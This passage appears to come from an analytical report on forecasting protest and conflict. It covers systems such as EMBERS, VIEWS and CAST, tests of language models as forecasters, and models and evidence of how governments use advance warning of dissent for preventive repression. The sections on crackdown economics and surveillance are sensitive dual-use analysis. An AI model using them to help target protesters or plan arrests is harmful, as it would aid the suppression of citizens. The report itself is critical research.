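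On these numbers, an aid agency that wants several days' notice of large disruptions can get most of it from news and blogs, without collecting people's social media posts. Social media mainly helps users who want to miss as few protests as possible, which is more likely to be a police force's goal than an aid agency's.

### Surprising protests and missed ones

Many protests are routine, and a forecaster can score well by predicting that they will recur. In the four-year review, Muthiah and colleagues therefore looked separately at surprising protests. They used the previous three months to estimate how many protests to expect for each combination of country, group and cause, and marked a combination as surprising if the actual number was more than five standard deviations from that estimate. This gave 13 country-months between May 2013 and October 2014, including the Brazilian protests of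 June 2013 and the Venezuelan student protests of early 2014. EMBERS had consistently higher recall on these than the base-rate method.

In the earlier evaluation, EMBERS scored nearly 0.5 quality points higher than the base-rate method, a three-month average, on protests well above recent levels in months of major unrest such as June 2013. In an ordinary month such as November 2013, the two scored about the same. The extra data EMBERS used therefore helped when protest was spreading but added little when conditions were stable. The base-rate method is easy to beat during a surge, though, because it repeats the past three months and so cannot predict one.

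It is also easier to predict that a wave of protest will grow than that it will start. In June 2013 a rise in bus fares set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history, and EMBERS missed the beginning. Once people were organising openly, it forecast the protests' growth and their spread to other cities. About 68% of its warnings in this period came from the planned-protest model. EMBERS issued a warning the day before some 5,000 protesters clashed with police near a football stadium in Fortaleza.

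Some of EMBERS's failures came partly from trouble reading dates. In March 2015 around a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff, and EMBERS badly underestimated the increase in protests. The team had recently switched to new date-reading software that did not support Portuguese, so they had translated its Spanish rules, and the translated rules missed many dates. In Mexico, EMBERS missed a one-day peak on 1 December 2014, partly because people wrote the date as "#1Dmx". A published test on past data would probably not have revealed either fault, because the researchers would have noticed the poor score and fixed the software first.

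Muthiah and colleagues argue that the limits of forecasting depend on whether a protest's cause and timing are known. When both are known, the protest is planned and a system can find it. Recurring protests, such as the weekly gatherings of mothers of the disappeared in Argentina, have known timing, so a system can learn the pattern. Spontaneous protests have a known cause but unknown timing, as when people are angry about corruption and then a video of police brutality brings them out. A forecaster would have to tell which videos will have this effect, a problem the team leaves to future research. When neither is known, as with the sudden rise of a new armed group, they think forecasting the start may be impossible and that models can at best track the momentum afterwards.

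### The ethics discussion

In the four-year review, Muthiah and colleagues discuss unusually directly whether anyone should build such a system. They argue that protests show a government what people care about most, because joining one takes effort. Elections and polls don't show how strongly people feel, because voters judge the past and rarely settle single issues, and answering a poll takes no effort. They add that if a forecast allowed a government to address a grievance early, people might cancel the protest, or fewer might attend, and everyone would avoid the disruption.

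They accept that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse the system. As a safeguard, they propose developing transparent and accountable democratic institutions rather than outlawing the science. They also think forecasts could do some good under dictatorships. Many authoritarian governments in Latin America, including those of Brazil, Chile and Mexico, negotiated a transition to democracy without a civil war. According to the theories they draw on, dictatorships collapse instead of negotiating because they lack credible information about what citizens think. A forecasting system could supply that information.

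These arguments have two problems. Accountable institutions are a safeguard only where they exist, and the discussion includes no proposed limits on who may receive the warnings, how long to keep people's posts or whether a summary may name organisers. A dictator who learns that people are angry can negotiate with them or arrest them, and the argument gives no reason to expect negotiation. To negotiate, a ruler needs to know what people are angry about and how widespread the anger is, which a monthly national summary could show. The exact city and date are more useful for sending food, rerouting traffic or sending police.

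### VIEWS and the difficulty of beating simple benchmarks

The best-known public systems today forecast armed violence. VIEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, publishes monthly forecasts, up to three years ahead, of how many people will die in armed conflict, but it does not forecast protest.

VIEWS also ran a public contest for other forecasters. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 entries from 13 teams. The teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths in conflicts involving a state, for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. According to one entry, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), teams had to submit by late June 2024, and the organisers stored the forecasts until the outcomes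 were known. Hegre and colleagues compare their article to a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers commit to a method before they see the results.

Each entry gave a range of possible death counts with probabilities, because an average can hide the risk that matters most. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2, but only the first is a warning of a possible massacre. Most of the correct answers were zero, because nobody dies in such conflicts in 87% of country-months, or in 99% of months in the grid squares, about 55 km wide, that VIEWS uses for Africa and the Middle East.

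In February 2025, according to PRIO, a simple benchmark called Conflictology led the live ranking for both countries and grid squares, ahead of all the entries. The organisers had included it for comparison, and it bases its forecast on a place's own recent death counts. Similarly, in an earlier VIEWS competition to forecast changes in the number of deaths, a forecast of "no change" beat most of the models on common measures.

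Live results can differ from tests on past data, even for a team near the top for grid squares. In tests on 2018–2023, the tree-based models in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) consistently beat a set of benchmarks built from conflict history. On the live forecasts in February 2025, the same family of models was behind Conflictology. That ranking covered only part of one year, and Hegre and colleagues expect scores to vary considerably from year to year, so it doesn't prove that the models are useless. Mittermaier and colleagues also note that the differences in score are tiny in absolute terms because nearly every answer is zero, and they found in a simulation that differences this small could still reflect a sizeable improvement. Their models were clearly better in countries that had some violence during the year, where a user would most need them.

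The choice of score can also change which forecast ranks best. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) compared forecasts for 2017–2019 and found that the combined VIEWS model, which its developers had tuned for squared error, had the lowest squared error. But it did worse than a forecast of no change on a measure that also penalises getting the direction of change wrong. A buyer should therefore ask whether the published score reflects the mistakes that matter for the intended use.

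VIEWS does have skill. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports that an earlier version, which combined many models, had an AUC of 0.948 for grid squares, against 0.632 for its baseline, and an average precision of 0.277, against 0.049. Most of that skill came from knowing where there had been fighting, since adding conflict history alone to the baseline raised the scores to 0.892 and 0.225. Mittermaier and colleagues likewise say that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out there.

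These scores may not apply to the current system. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders, says the team rewrote its forecasting software and now produces all its forecasts with the new version. The forecasts and the code are public, so anyone can score the new version as results come in.

### What CAST forecasts and how to score it

ACLED's Conflict Alert System, CAST, forecasts the number of violent events instead of deaths. It does not forecast protests or riots, but it uses recent ones to help predict the next month's battles. Its other inputs include recent violence in neighbouring provinces, peace agreements, population and infant mortality.

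Each week ACLED produces new CAST forecasts for the next six four-week periods. A tree-based model makes separate forecasts for provinces, countries and the world, which may not add up. If the forecasts for a country's provinces sum to 40 attacks but the national forecast is 50, a further step adjusts all the figures as little as possible until they agree. ACLED then calculates how far off the forecasts for each place would have been in the past, and uses those errors to set a high and a low scenario. In ACLED (2025), the forecast for April 2025 was 14,267 violent events worldwide.

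ACLED gives no overall accuracy figure in its description of the method, but says that accuracy measures for past forecasts appear with each update. Its *CAST monthly results* lists the forecasts next to the observed counts. A user can therefore check how accurate CAST has been in a particular province, which is more useful than a global average. The simplest benchmark is the province's moving average, which the CAST dashboard displays.

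Evaluators should wait a few months before checking a forecast, because of the late reports described earlier. If CAST had forecast 800 events for a week like the African one whose count rose from 445 to 870, the forecast would have looked far too high at first and slightly too low by December.

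## Tests of language models as forecasters of conflict and protest

EMBERS, VIEWS and CAST each needed a specialist team, and each forecasts only certain kinds of event. An AI assistant will give a probability for any town and week a user types in. Its accuracy depends on the model and on the information the model gets before it forecasts.

Researchers test models in two ways. In one, the model receives only a question, such as whether violence in Sudan will rise next month, and answers from what it learned in training. In the other, it also receives recent news, event data or both. The second is closer to real use, because current assistants can search the web. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The model writes search queries, software fetches and ranks articles published before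 the forecast date, and the model reasons from the top-ranked articles to an answer.

### When the model has already seen the outcome

Every language model has a knowledge cut-off, the latest date that its training text covers. A model with a cut-off of December 2023 can correctly answer a forecasting question about a coup in August 2023 by recalling the event. According to Lee and colleagues, some of the studies that claimed near-expert accuracy in 2024 had this flaw. Others used too few questions to support their claims, or allowed search results to include articles written after the event.

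This is the data leakage described earlier, but it is harder to remove here because researchers cannot simply delete a year from a finished model. Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date does not work reliably either. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes this to models' inability to separate what they know from before that date from what they know from after it.

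Limiting a web search by date can also fail to hide what happened later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search that returned an article on how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of what happened on 6 January 2021, so its presence in the results was a clue. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. A researcher who writes questions about protests from old newspaper reports will ask mostly about towns where people did protest, and a model that always answers yes will look skilled. The forecasting tournaments discussed below avoid these problems by asking about events that have not happened yet, but the conflict studies use past events.

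### Forecasting conflict from memory and with data

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two set-ups using GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, a weaker model that anyone can download. It covered Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran, with about 59 months per country between 2020 and 2024. The models had to predict whether conflict in the coming month would escalate, ease, stay stable or be absent, and how many people would die. In the second set-up, they also received a summary of three months of news, weekly death counts, and two GDELT scores for the tone of the coverage and the hostility of the events.

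GPT-4's most impressive result from memory was 83% accuracy in Somalia, after the researchers converted its death estimates into the four categories. They take this as a sign that it had learned useful patterns. But in all five countries, a model that gave the same answer every month would get exactly the precision and recall the paper reports. Like the earlier baseline that always predicts calm, such a forecast can score well without ever predicting a change.

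Giving GPT-4 news and data had mixed results. When it chose a category directly, its accuracy fell in four countries and stayed the same in Ethiopia. Its score on a measure that weights rare and common categories equally rose in Sudan, Israel and Iran but fell in Somalia. The average error in its estimates of deaths fell from 176 to 97 for Iran but rose from 326 to 363 for Somalia. Nemkova and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 benefited consistently, which these results do not support.

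Their tables may also contain copying errors. GPT-4's scores for Ethiopia are identical to four decimal places with and without the news, and LLaMA-2's scores for Israel without news match GPT-4's with news. The apparent improvement for Israel may therefore not be real. Much of the test period also fell before the models' training cut-offs, so the models could have scored higher by recalling outcomes, but most scores were still low.

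### Where the models' knowledge was thinnest

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* groups 22 countries by how many English-language articles GDELT records per conflict event in ACLED. The ratio ranges from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. The least-covered group, with two or fewer articles per event, includes Myanmar, Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen.

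GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B received only a country's name and a 30-day period, and had to say whether conflict deaths would exceed 130% of their recent level. They did so in 132 of the 660 test cases. In a second run, the models also received three monthly counts of ACLED events. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When a fifth of cases escalate, a forecaster who always predicts escalation has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2. That gives an F1 of 0.33 without any skill.

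| Forecast | Least covered | Middle | Most covered | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "escalation" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Llama, country name only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country name only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |

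Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries, so it scored the same there as the "always" rule. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed all five escalations that occurred. The paper concludes that these models sort countries into violent and calm ones instead of forecasting. That description is fair, but a model given only a name and a date has little else to base a forecast on, particularly when the date is after its training cut-off.

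Thin coverage explains only part of the failure. GPT-4o missed six of seven escalations in Somalia, but it also missed all 11 in Ethiopia and every one in Colombia, Lebanon and Syria, which are in the middle group.

Event counts made the overall scores worse, which is more surprising because a simple regression did better with data from the same source. But the comparison is uneven, because the regression had learned from 968 earlier cases with known outcomes and used deaths in the 30 days just before the forecast. The language models saw counts of events, not deaths, and only for the three months before those 30 days. No analyst could tell from such figures whether killings had just begun to rise. The effect of adding the counts also varied by country. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.75 in Myanmar, which had only three escalations, and fell from 0.33 to zero in the Democratic Republic of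 Congo. A user who pastes a few monthly totals into an assistant should not expect a good forecast.

Richer data helped only slightly. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave the same two models 60 days of conflict statistics, socioeconomic indicators, news topics and the output of two machine-learning models. The models had to predict whether deaths in the next two weeks would exceed 130% of their recent level in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar or Ukraine. Llama scored an F1 of 0.278 when it answered once and 0.296 when it also had to reconsider. The highest score, 0.379, came when Llama had to name the source of its doubt, such as conflicting reports, and a fixed rule then set the next step, such as comparing the reports one by one. When the source of doubt was chosen at random, the score was 0.338, a difference that could be due to chance.

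Deaths rose that much in 65 of the 310 cases, so always predicting escalation would have scored 0.347, well above Llama's single answer and not far below the best version. The best version's scores imply that it caught 44 of the 65 escalations with about 167 warnings. About 26% of those warnings were right, compared with the 21% of all cases that escalated. After recalibration, every version had a Brier score of about 0.166, the same as a constant forecast of 21% would get.

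In these studies, the models showed little or no skill at predicting when a conflict would get worse. But the models are old. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B came out in 2024.

### What news text added in Bolivia

The Bolivian roadblock study is closer to the subject of protest. Its language models are small programs that turn text into labels or numbers, and they cannot hold a conversation. It can still show how much the news adds to a statistical forecast. The preferred version works in four steps:

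1. Forecasting software called Prophet fits weekly and yearly patterns to the record of roadblocks and projects them over the next seven days.
2. One language model scores each headline for its relevance to roadblocks, and another converts it into 384 numbers that represent its meaning.
3. The system averages these numbers over each day's headlines, giving more weight to the relevant ones.
4. A model made of decision trees combines the averages with the seasonal projection and the volume of news. A final adjustment brings its probabilities into line with past frequencies.

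The system does not forecast which of the six routes will be blocked, because more than 90% of the headlines did not name a road.

One day ahead, the seasonal pattern alone had a Brier score of 0.247 and an AUC of 0.628. Adding the text improved these to 0.220 and 0.677. Seven days ahead, adding the text improved the Brier score from 0.258 to 0.239 but lowered the AUC from 0.604 to 0.578, so the probabilities became more accurate while the ranking of days got worse. Some of the gain came from correcting a weak baseline, since the seasonal pattern alone had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of the average rate.

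Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti also compared their system with four outside models. Logistic regression and LightGBM, another method that uses decision trees, had the same inputs as the fullest version of the system. SARIMA, the standard method mentioned earlier, used only the past record of roadblocks. The fourth, a tree-based model, was also told whether there had been roadblocks on recent days. Its AUC for forecasts one day ahead was 0.474, worse than guessing, although SARIMA did well with the same record, so the fourth model probably had a fault. If so, we cannot tell from the study how much text would add to a good model of recent roadblocks.

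SARIMA and a constant forecast of the average rate use no text, so comparing them with the system that does gives a rough estimate of how much text helps. At each lead time, the system's Brier score was 1% to 5% lower than that of the better of these two forecasts.

The news text can change individual forecasts a great deal. For two days in June 2026, the full system gave probabilities above 70%, while the seasonal pattern alone gave 19% and 15%. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti do not report whether roadblocks followed. The study did not test a current assistant, which would probably get more from the news than these small models did because it could read whole articles, recognise local idioms and pick out the date of an announced march.

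### Newer models on general questions

Progress has been fast since those models came out. ForecastBench is a continuing test that uses only questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Lee and colleagues report that in summer 2024 Llama-2-70B had a Brier score above 0.2 on this test, GPT-4o scored 0.133, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.096.

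The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answers the same questions as ten professional forecasters. The professionals' answers stay hidden from the bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie, as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. If the professionals gave a 60% probability to what happened, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it about 49%, and −0.26 would mean 59.8%. The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

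These results came from much newer models. In a survey after the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed respondents outside Metaculus all reported using GPT-5.2 or later, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Stronger models have come out since. The extra reasoning that newer models do before answering also seems to improve their forecasts. Metaculus compared eight models at a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher setting.

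Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company that sells AI forecasts, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged the models to be close to the level of the best people.

It is less clear how well this skill carries over to unrest. The tournaments cover subjects as varied as petrol prices and Tesla's deliveries, and the published averages do not show conflict separately. ForecastBench is more relevant, because ACLED is one of five databases from which it generates questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these database questions in a preliminary table. But it gives no separate score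 for ACLED, and the other four databases cover share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia, so an entry could rank highly even if it forecast riots badly.

The human forecasts on ForecastBench also date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions settled so far lean towards short periods and database questions, whereas its clients mostly ask about new crises with little data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this argument, but a protest in a remote district fits its description of a new crisis with little data well.

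The poor scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence of what a current assistant can do with good search results. A tie on general questions also does not show that an assistant can predict which district will see a march next week, and none of these tests measured whether a current model can.

### How much an assistant adds

An assistant probably adds little accuracy for a government with experienced analysts. Such a government can already buy event data and run statistical models, and it has officials in the districts and confidential reports that an assistant can't find on the web. The Bolivian gain of 1% to 5% is a rough guide to what automated reading of public news adds to a simple statistical forecast. A current assistant should do better, but a government that already has people reading the local press would gain less.

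The saving in labour is larger. A team of analysts can study a few places closely, while an assistant can read the news for 300 districts every morning and show them where to look first. It can also give a second opinion about as good as a professional team's on national questions, such as whether a general strike will go ahead.

A government with few analysts gains much more, because its alternative may be no regular forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He estimates that general assistants are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Metaculus's own simple bots use one news search, about 30 lines of instructions and the combined result of five attempts. The best one finished 18th of 173 in spring 2026, and hobbyists built seven of the top ten. An office with one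 competent programmer could build a bot like Metaculus's within days.

An assistant's forecasts would be good mainly for national questions that the press covers widely. Many governments with few analysts are in countries that get little press coverage, so an assistant would have less to read about the places they most need to know about. To forecast unrest by district, such a government should start with the record of recent unrest, which is free and hard to improve on as a predictor. An assistant would probably help most with these forecasts by writing code to keep that record up to date and by finding announcements of planned protests.

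A country's security service usually has more analysts and better sources than its disaster agency, so an assistant's forecasts would probably add more to what the disaster agency knows.

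## What governments do with advance knowledge of dissent: models and measurements

Suppose a government loses 40 from a crackdown, counting police wages, closed shops and public anger, and 100 from a protest. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio matters. If the chance of a protest next week is 30%, the average loss from waiting is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is less than 40, so the government waits. The two losses are equal when the chance is 40/100, or 40%, and above that the government does better by cracking down.

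A forecaster now sorts those weeks into risky ones, with a 70% chance of protest, and calm ones, with a 10% chance. For the average to stay at 30%, a third of the weeks must be risky. The government cracks down in that third, so better information has increased repression.

If the chance is 50% without a forecast, the expected loss from waiting is 50, and the government cracks down every week. Suppose a forecast splits these weeks into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 10% chance. The government can leave the 10% group alone, which halves the number of crackdowns. The table gives the results over 300 district-weeks, assuming that a crackdown always works.

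| Chance of protest | Forecast | Crackdowns | Crackdowns with no protest coming | Protests that go ahead | Average cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 0 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| 30% | 70% or 10% | 100 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | None | 300 | 150 | 0 | 40 |
| 50% | 90% or 10% | 150 | 15 | 15 | 25 |

Both forecasts save the government money, so it has a reason to buy either. The first hurts citizens who want to protest, because it leads to 100 crackdowns and stops 70 protests, but they benefit from the second because it eliminates half of the crackdowns and lets 15 protests go ahead.

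A forecast changes what the government does only if it moves some weeks across the break-even point. With or without the forecast, the government would crack down even at a 10% chance if its loss from a crackdown were only 5, and would wait even at a 70% chance if that loss were 80.

Making crackdowns easier lowers the chance of protest at which a crackdown becomes worthwhile for the government. Unlike improving the forecast, it can therefore only increase the number of crackdowns. An AI assistant could improve the forecast by estimating the chance of a protest, or make a crackdown easier by planning the arrests.

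### How a successful crackdown spoils the forecast's score

In the first example, the forecaster gave 100 warnings at 70%. If the government had ignored them, 70 protests would have followed, a precision of 70%. Instead, it cracked down successfully each time, so no protests followed and all 100 warnings look like false alarms. The only recorded protests are the 20 in weeks rated 10%, so precision and recall are both zero. The AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.32, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the forecast probabilities were exactly right.

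Nobody can tell from these records which 70 of the warnings were correct. An evaluator who knows when the government acted could leave those weeks out, but only the weeks rated 10% would remain, and they can't be used to check the 70% warnings. If crackdowns prevented only half of the protests, 35 protests would follow the 100 warnings, and the forecaster would seem badly overconfident.

Retraining can make the problem worse. A model fitted to these records would associate the signs that used to precede protest with calm. It would then assign a low probability of protest to the riskiest weeks, so the government would stop cracking down and protests would return without warning. An early-warning team that mediates should therefore record what it did after each warning.

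### Why preventive governments face surprising protests

In the worked decision, organisers do not react to the government. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) keeps the break-even rule but lets the opposition choose how to plan. The paper begins with two episodes in Zimbabwe. In March 2011 the authorities mobilised riot police and arrested organisers ahead of an opposition march, and the march did not take place. In August 2018 soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election. The paper calls the first kind of repression prevention and the second suppression, which correspond to preventive and responsive repression here.

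Their game has four steps:

1. Citizens either have a grievance or do not, and the opposition knows which.
2. If they have one, the opposition can announce a protest publicly, plan one in secret or do nothing. An announcement is free, but secrecy takes effort, and only the opposition knows how much.
3. The regime sees every announcement and picks up clues about secret plans, for example from informers or intercepted messages.
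4. The regime decides whether to block protest, for instance by closing public spaces, cutting off the internet or stationing police at likely sites.

The regime blocks protest when it puts the probability above a cutoff:

cutoff = cost of blocking / cost of a protest (but never more than 1)

With costs of 40 and 100, the cutoff is 0.4. Andirin and colleagues define a regime's preventiveness as 1 minus the cutoff, here 0.6.

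An announced protest is certain to happen unless the regime blocks it. Any regime whose cutoff for blocking is below 100% will therefore block every announced protest, so the opposition stops announcing them. The protests that still happen are those whose organisers hid them well enough to keep the regime's estimate of their likelihood at or below 40%. A forecaster with the same information as the regime would never have given more than a 40% chance to a protest that took place. The Zimbabwean political scientist John Makumbe predicted after the failed 2011 march that when protest did come, the state would be "caught napping".

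A poor forecasting score in such a country may therefore come from repression as well as from a poor model. Tests on past data have a related problem, because the training records contain only the protests the government failed to prevent.

The same reasoning lets outsiders estimate how preventive a government is. If they can predict some protests with 80% confidence and those protests still go ahead, the cutoff must be at least 0.8 and preventiveness at most 0.2. They can't estimate preventiveness from the number of protests alone, because a country with protests on half of all days might have a tolerant government and an opposition that often stays at home, or a repressive government and an opposition that is good at keeping secrets.

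### How sanctions can encourage prevention

In a further stage of the game, a protest that goes ahead may grow into a revolution, and the regime decides whether to suppress it by force. If foreign governments punish the regime for shooting protesters, each protest becomes more harmful to the regime, giving it more reason to prevent protests. If sanctions raised the regime's loss from a protest in the worked decision from 100 to 160, the cutoff would fall from 40% to 25%, and a government that used to wait at a 30% chance of protest would crack down. If foreign governments punish only prevention, the regime will face more protests and may suppress more of them by force.

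Andirin and colleagues found evidence that sanctions favour prevention in this way. In non-OECD countries, the chance that foreign governments announced sanctions over human rights or democracy in a given month was about 0.65% when the country's government had used neither kind of repression against protest. Suppression in the previous month raised it to about 1.2%. Prevention had no detectable effect, but the data are too noisy to establish that the effects of suppression and prevention differ.

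A forecasting tool could therefore be especially attractive to a government that worries about its reputation abroad, because it helps the government stop protests early, when there is less to film.

### Measuring prevention from security alerts

Andirin and colleagues measured prevention using alerts from Crisis24, a company that warns business clients about strikes, storms, crime and protests. The data cover 150 countries with at least a million people each, from 2010 to 2019. Analysts usually needed two reliable, independent sources to issue an alert. About half of the protests in the data appear in an alert issued at least a day ahead, so the researchers can tell which protests outsiders could foresee.

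On their main index, a country scores 0 for preventiveness in a month with at least one protest flagged in advance, and 1 in any other month. A score of 1 is only an upper limit, because a month also scores 1 if nobody wanted to protest or if a tolerant government happened to face only spontaneous marches.

They tried to narrow this range with a forecasting model that also used web searches, news and social media. The new indices were nearly identical to the simple one, and their monthly changes had correlations above 0.949. Most of the predictive information was already in the alerts. A government would also gain little from adding these public signals to a good list of announced protests.

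Nobody has a complete record of protests, so the researchers first checked Crisis24's alerts against natural disasters, which instruments record. Crisis24 had flagged a disaster in 89% of the country-months with the most severe disasters, compared with 38% for a similar database of US diplomatic warnings. Its coverage of protests is much less complete. An expert's list of protests in large Iranian cities included 89% of the protests in Crisis24, but Crisis24 had only 24% of the protests on the list. GDELT had 76% of them, but only 49% of the protests in GDELT matched the list. The index is built from protests that probably happened, but it misses many others, and a missed announcement makes a government look more preventive than it is.

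The index was then checked against seven episodes of martial law or emergency rule. In Bahrain in 2011, it rose during martial law, from March to June, even though protests and clashes went on all year, so it was measuring more than the absence of protest. In Thailand, martial law formally ended in April 2015, but the index stayed high in several later months, in line with reports that the restrictions had continued. It also fell in months under martial law when rubber farmers had planned protests. This shows a weakness, because a government may tolerate farmers while banning its political opponents, and a single monthly score cannot show both.

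Across the seven episodes, preventiveness rose by an average of 0.37 in the six months after repression increased in practice. When the researchers assigned the episodes to random countries and months, 97.5% of the results were below 0.17. After formal declarations of emergency, preventiveness rose by only 0.15, which could be due to chance. The larger result depends on the researchers' judgement of when repression began and ended in practice, which they publish so that others can check it.

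They also found that preventiveness increased by 4.5 percentage points when the price of a country's commodity exports rose by about 10%. Higher prices raise government revenue almost at once but reach the rest of the economy later, so governments probably prevent more because they have more money. Suppression showed no similar pattern. If prevention depends partly on budget, tools that make it cheaper could have the same effect as extra revenue.

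### What happens when technology helps both sides

Dragu and Lupu ask what happens when the same technology makes it cheaper both to organise dissent and to prevent it, as mobile phones do. In their model, a government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, *r*, while an opposition chooses how much to put into mobilising, *p*. In a simple numerical version, *r* is also the chance that the government stops the opposition from organising at all, and *p* is the chance that an opposition that does organise brings the government down. Each side's effort costs its square divided by 2*t*, where *t* is the level of technology, so effort gets cheaper as technology improves. The payoffs are:

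government: 1 − *p*(1 − *r*) − *r*²/(2*t*)

opposition: *p*(1 − *r*) − *p*²/(2*t*)

The government's best choice is *r* = *tp*, so it represses more when it expects more opposition. The opposition's best choice is *p* = *t*(1 − *r*), so it mobilises less when it expects more repression. Solving the two together gives:

*r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²)

| Technology, *t* | Preventive repression, *r* | Mobilising effort, *p* | Chance the government falls |
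|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |

Repression rises with every improvement in technology. The government's risk of falling rises at first, peaks at *t* = 0.58 and then declines. Dragu and Lupu describe this peak as the point beyond which the opposition reduces its effort, but by their formula the opposition's effort keeps growing until *t* = 1. Between *t* = 0.58 and *t* = 1, the government therefore becomes safer even though the opposition tries harder.

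Preventive repression increases even when the technology helps only the opposition, because the government expects more dissent and responds in advance. The government would rather block such a technology. When the technology helps only the government, repression rises, mobilisation falls and the government becomes steadily safer. Dragu and Lupu give facial recognition as a likely example. A protest forecast that only a ministry can see would be another example.

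Dragu and Lupu's finding that repression always rises seems to conflict with the worked decision, in which a forecast could halve the number of crackdowns. The two make different assumptions about what technology does. In Dragu and Lupu's model, it reduces the effort each unit of repression takes, and the government never directs that effort at people who would have stayed at home. A forecast can reduce repression only by sparing such people, so their model leaves out that benefit. Theory alone does not settle which effect will be larger for a tool that both improves information and makes repression easier.

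### When being watched helps people coordinate

Surveillance can also change what citizens do. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* models a government that is unsure of conditions in the country and has to decide whether to repress. Surveillance can create a climate of fear because people expect a better-informed government to repress more. But it can also encourage dissent when citizens have some public information in common, because people who know the government is watching have a reason to show it what is wrong.

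Suppose a town knows that officials monitor complaints about water prices. A resident who would otherwise stay home might join a march because officials will notice it, and neighbours who have read the same news might reason the same way. Their coordination makes it harder for the government to learn how discontented residents are, since a crowd may be large partly because people knew officials were watching. In Nandong's model, this distortion lowers the expected level of repression.

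A government that openly forecasts unrest might therefore get more of it. On this account, how well advanced surveillance works depends on how much repression people expect, so the same system could silence one population and mobilise another.

### China: more arrests and slower growth in public services

The largest set of measurements comes from Chinese counties. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, assumes that rulers can keep order by arresting determined opponents or by spending on services that keep everyone else content. Arrests take fewer resources when the police know whom to arrest, and without that knowledge rulers have to rely more on services. Xu therefore expected better surveillance to lead to more arrests and less spending on services.

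The test uses the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme that reached different counties at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

Xu used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in counties that had a completed system with changes in counties that did not yet have one. This removes fixed differences between counties, but it is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. For the first phase, Xu used the budgets of more than 2,700 counties from 1994 to 2007. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 11.6% relative to the other counties. Adjusting instead for the previous year's spending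 gave 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

To measure the cameras' effect, Xu counted 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 in a US congressional commission's database. Counties with the new cameras detained about 0.095 more activists a year than would otherwise have been expected. The average was 0.13, so the increase is relatively large, but it amounts to roughly one extra detention per county every ten years. The database depends on what human rights groups can find out, so many detentions are probably missing. By 2017, detentions in the camera counties had fallen back to the level of the other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most active dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

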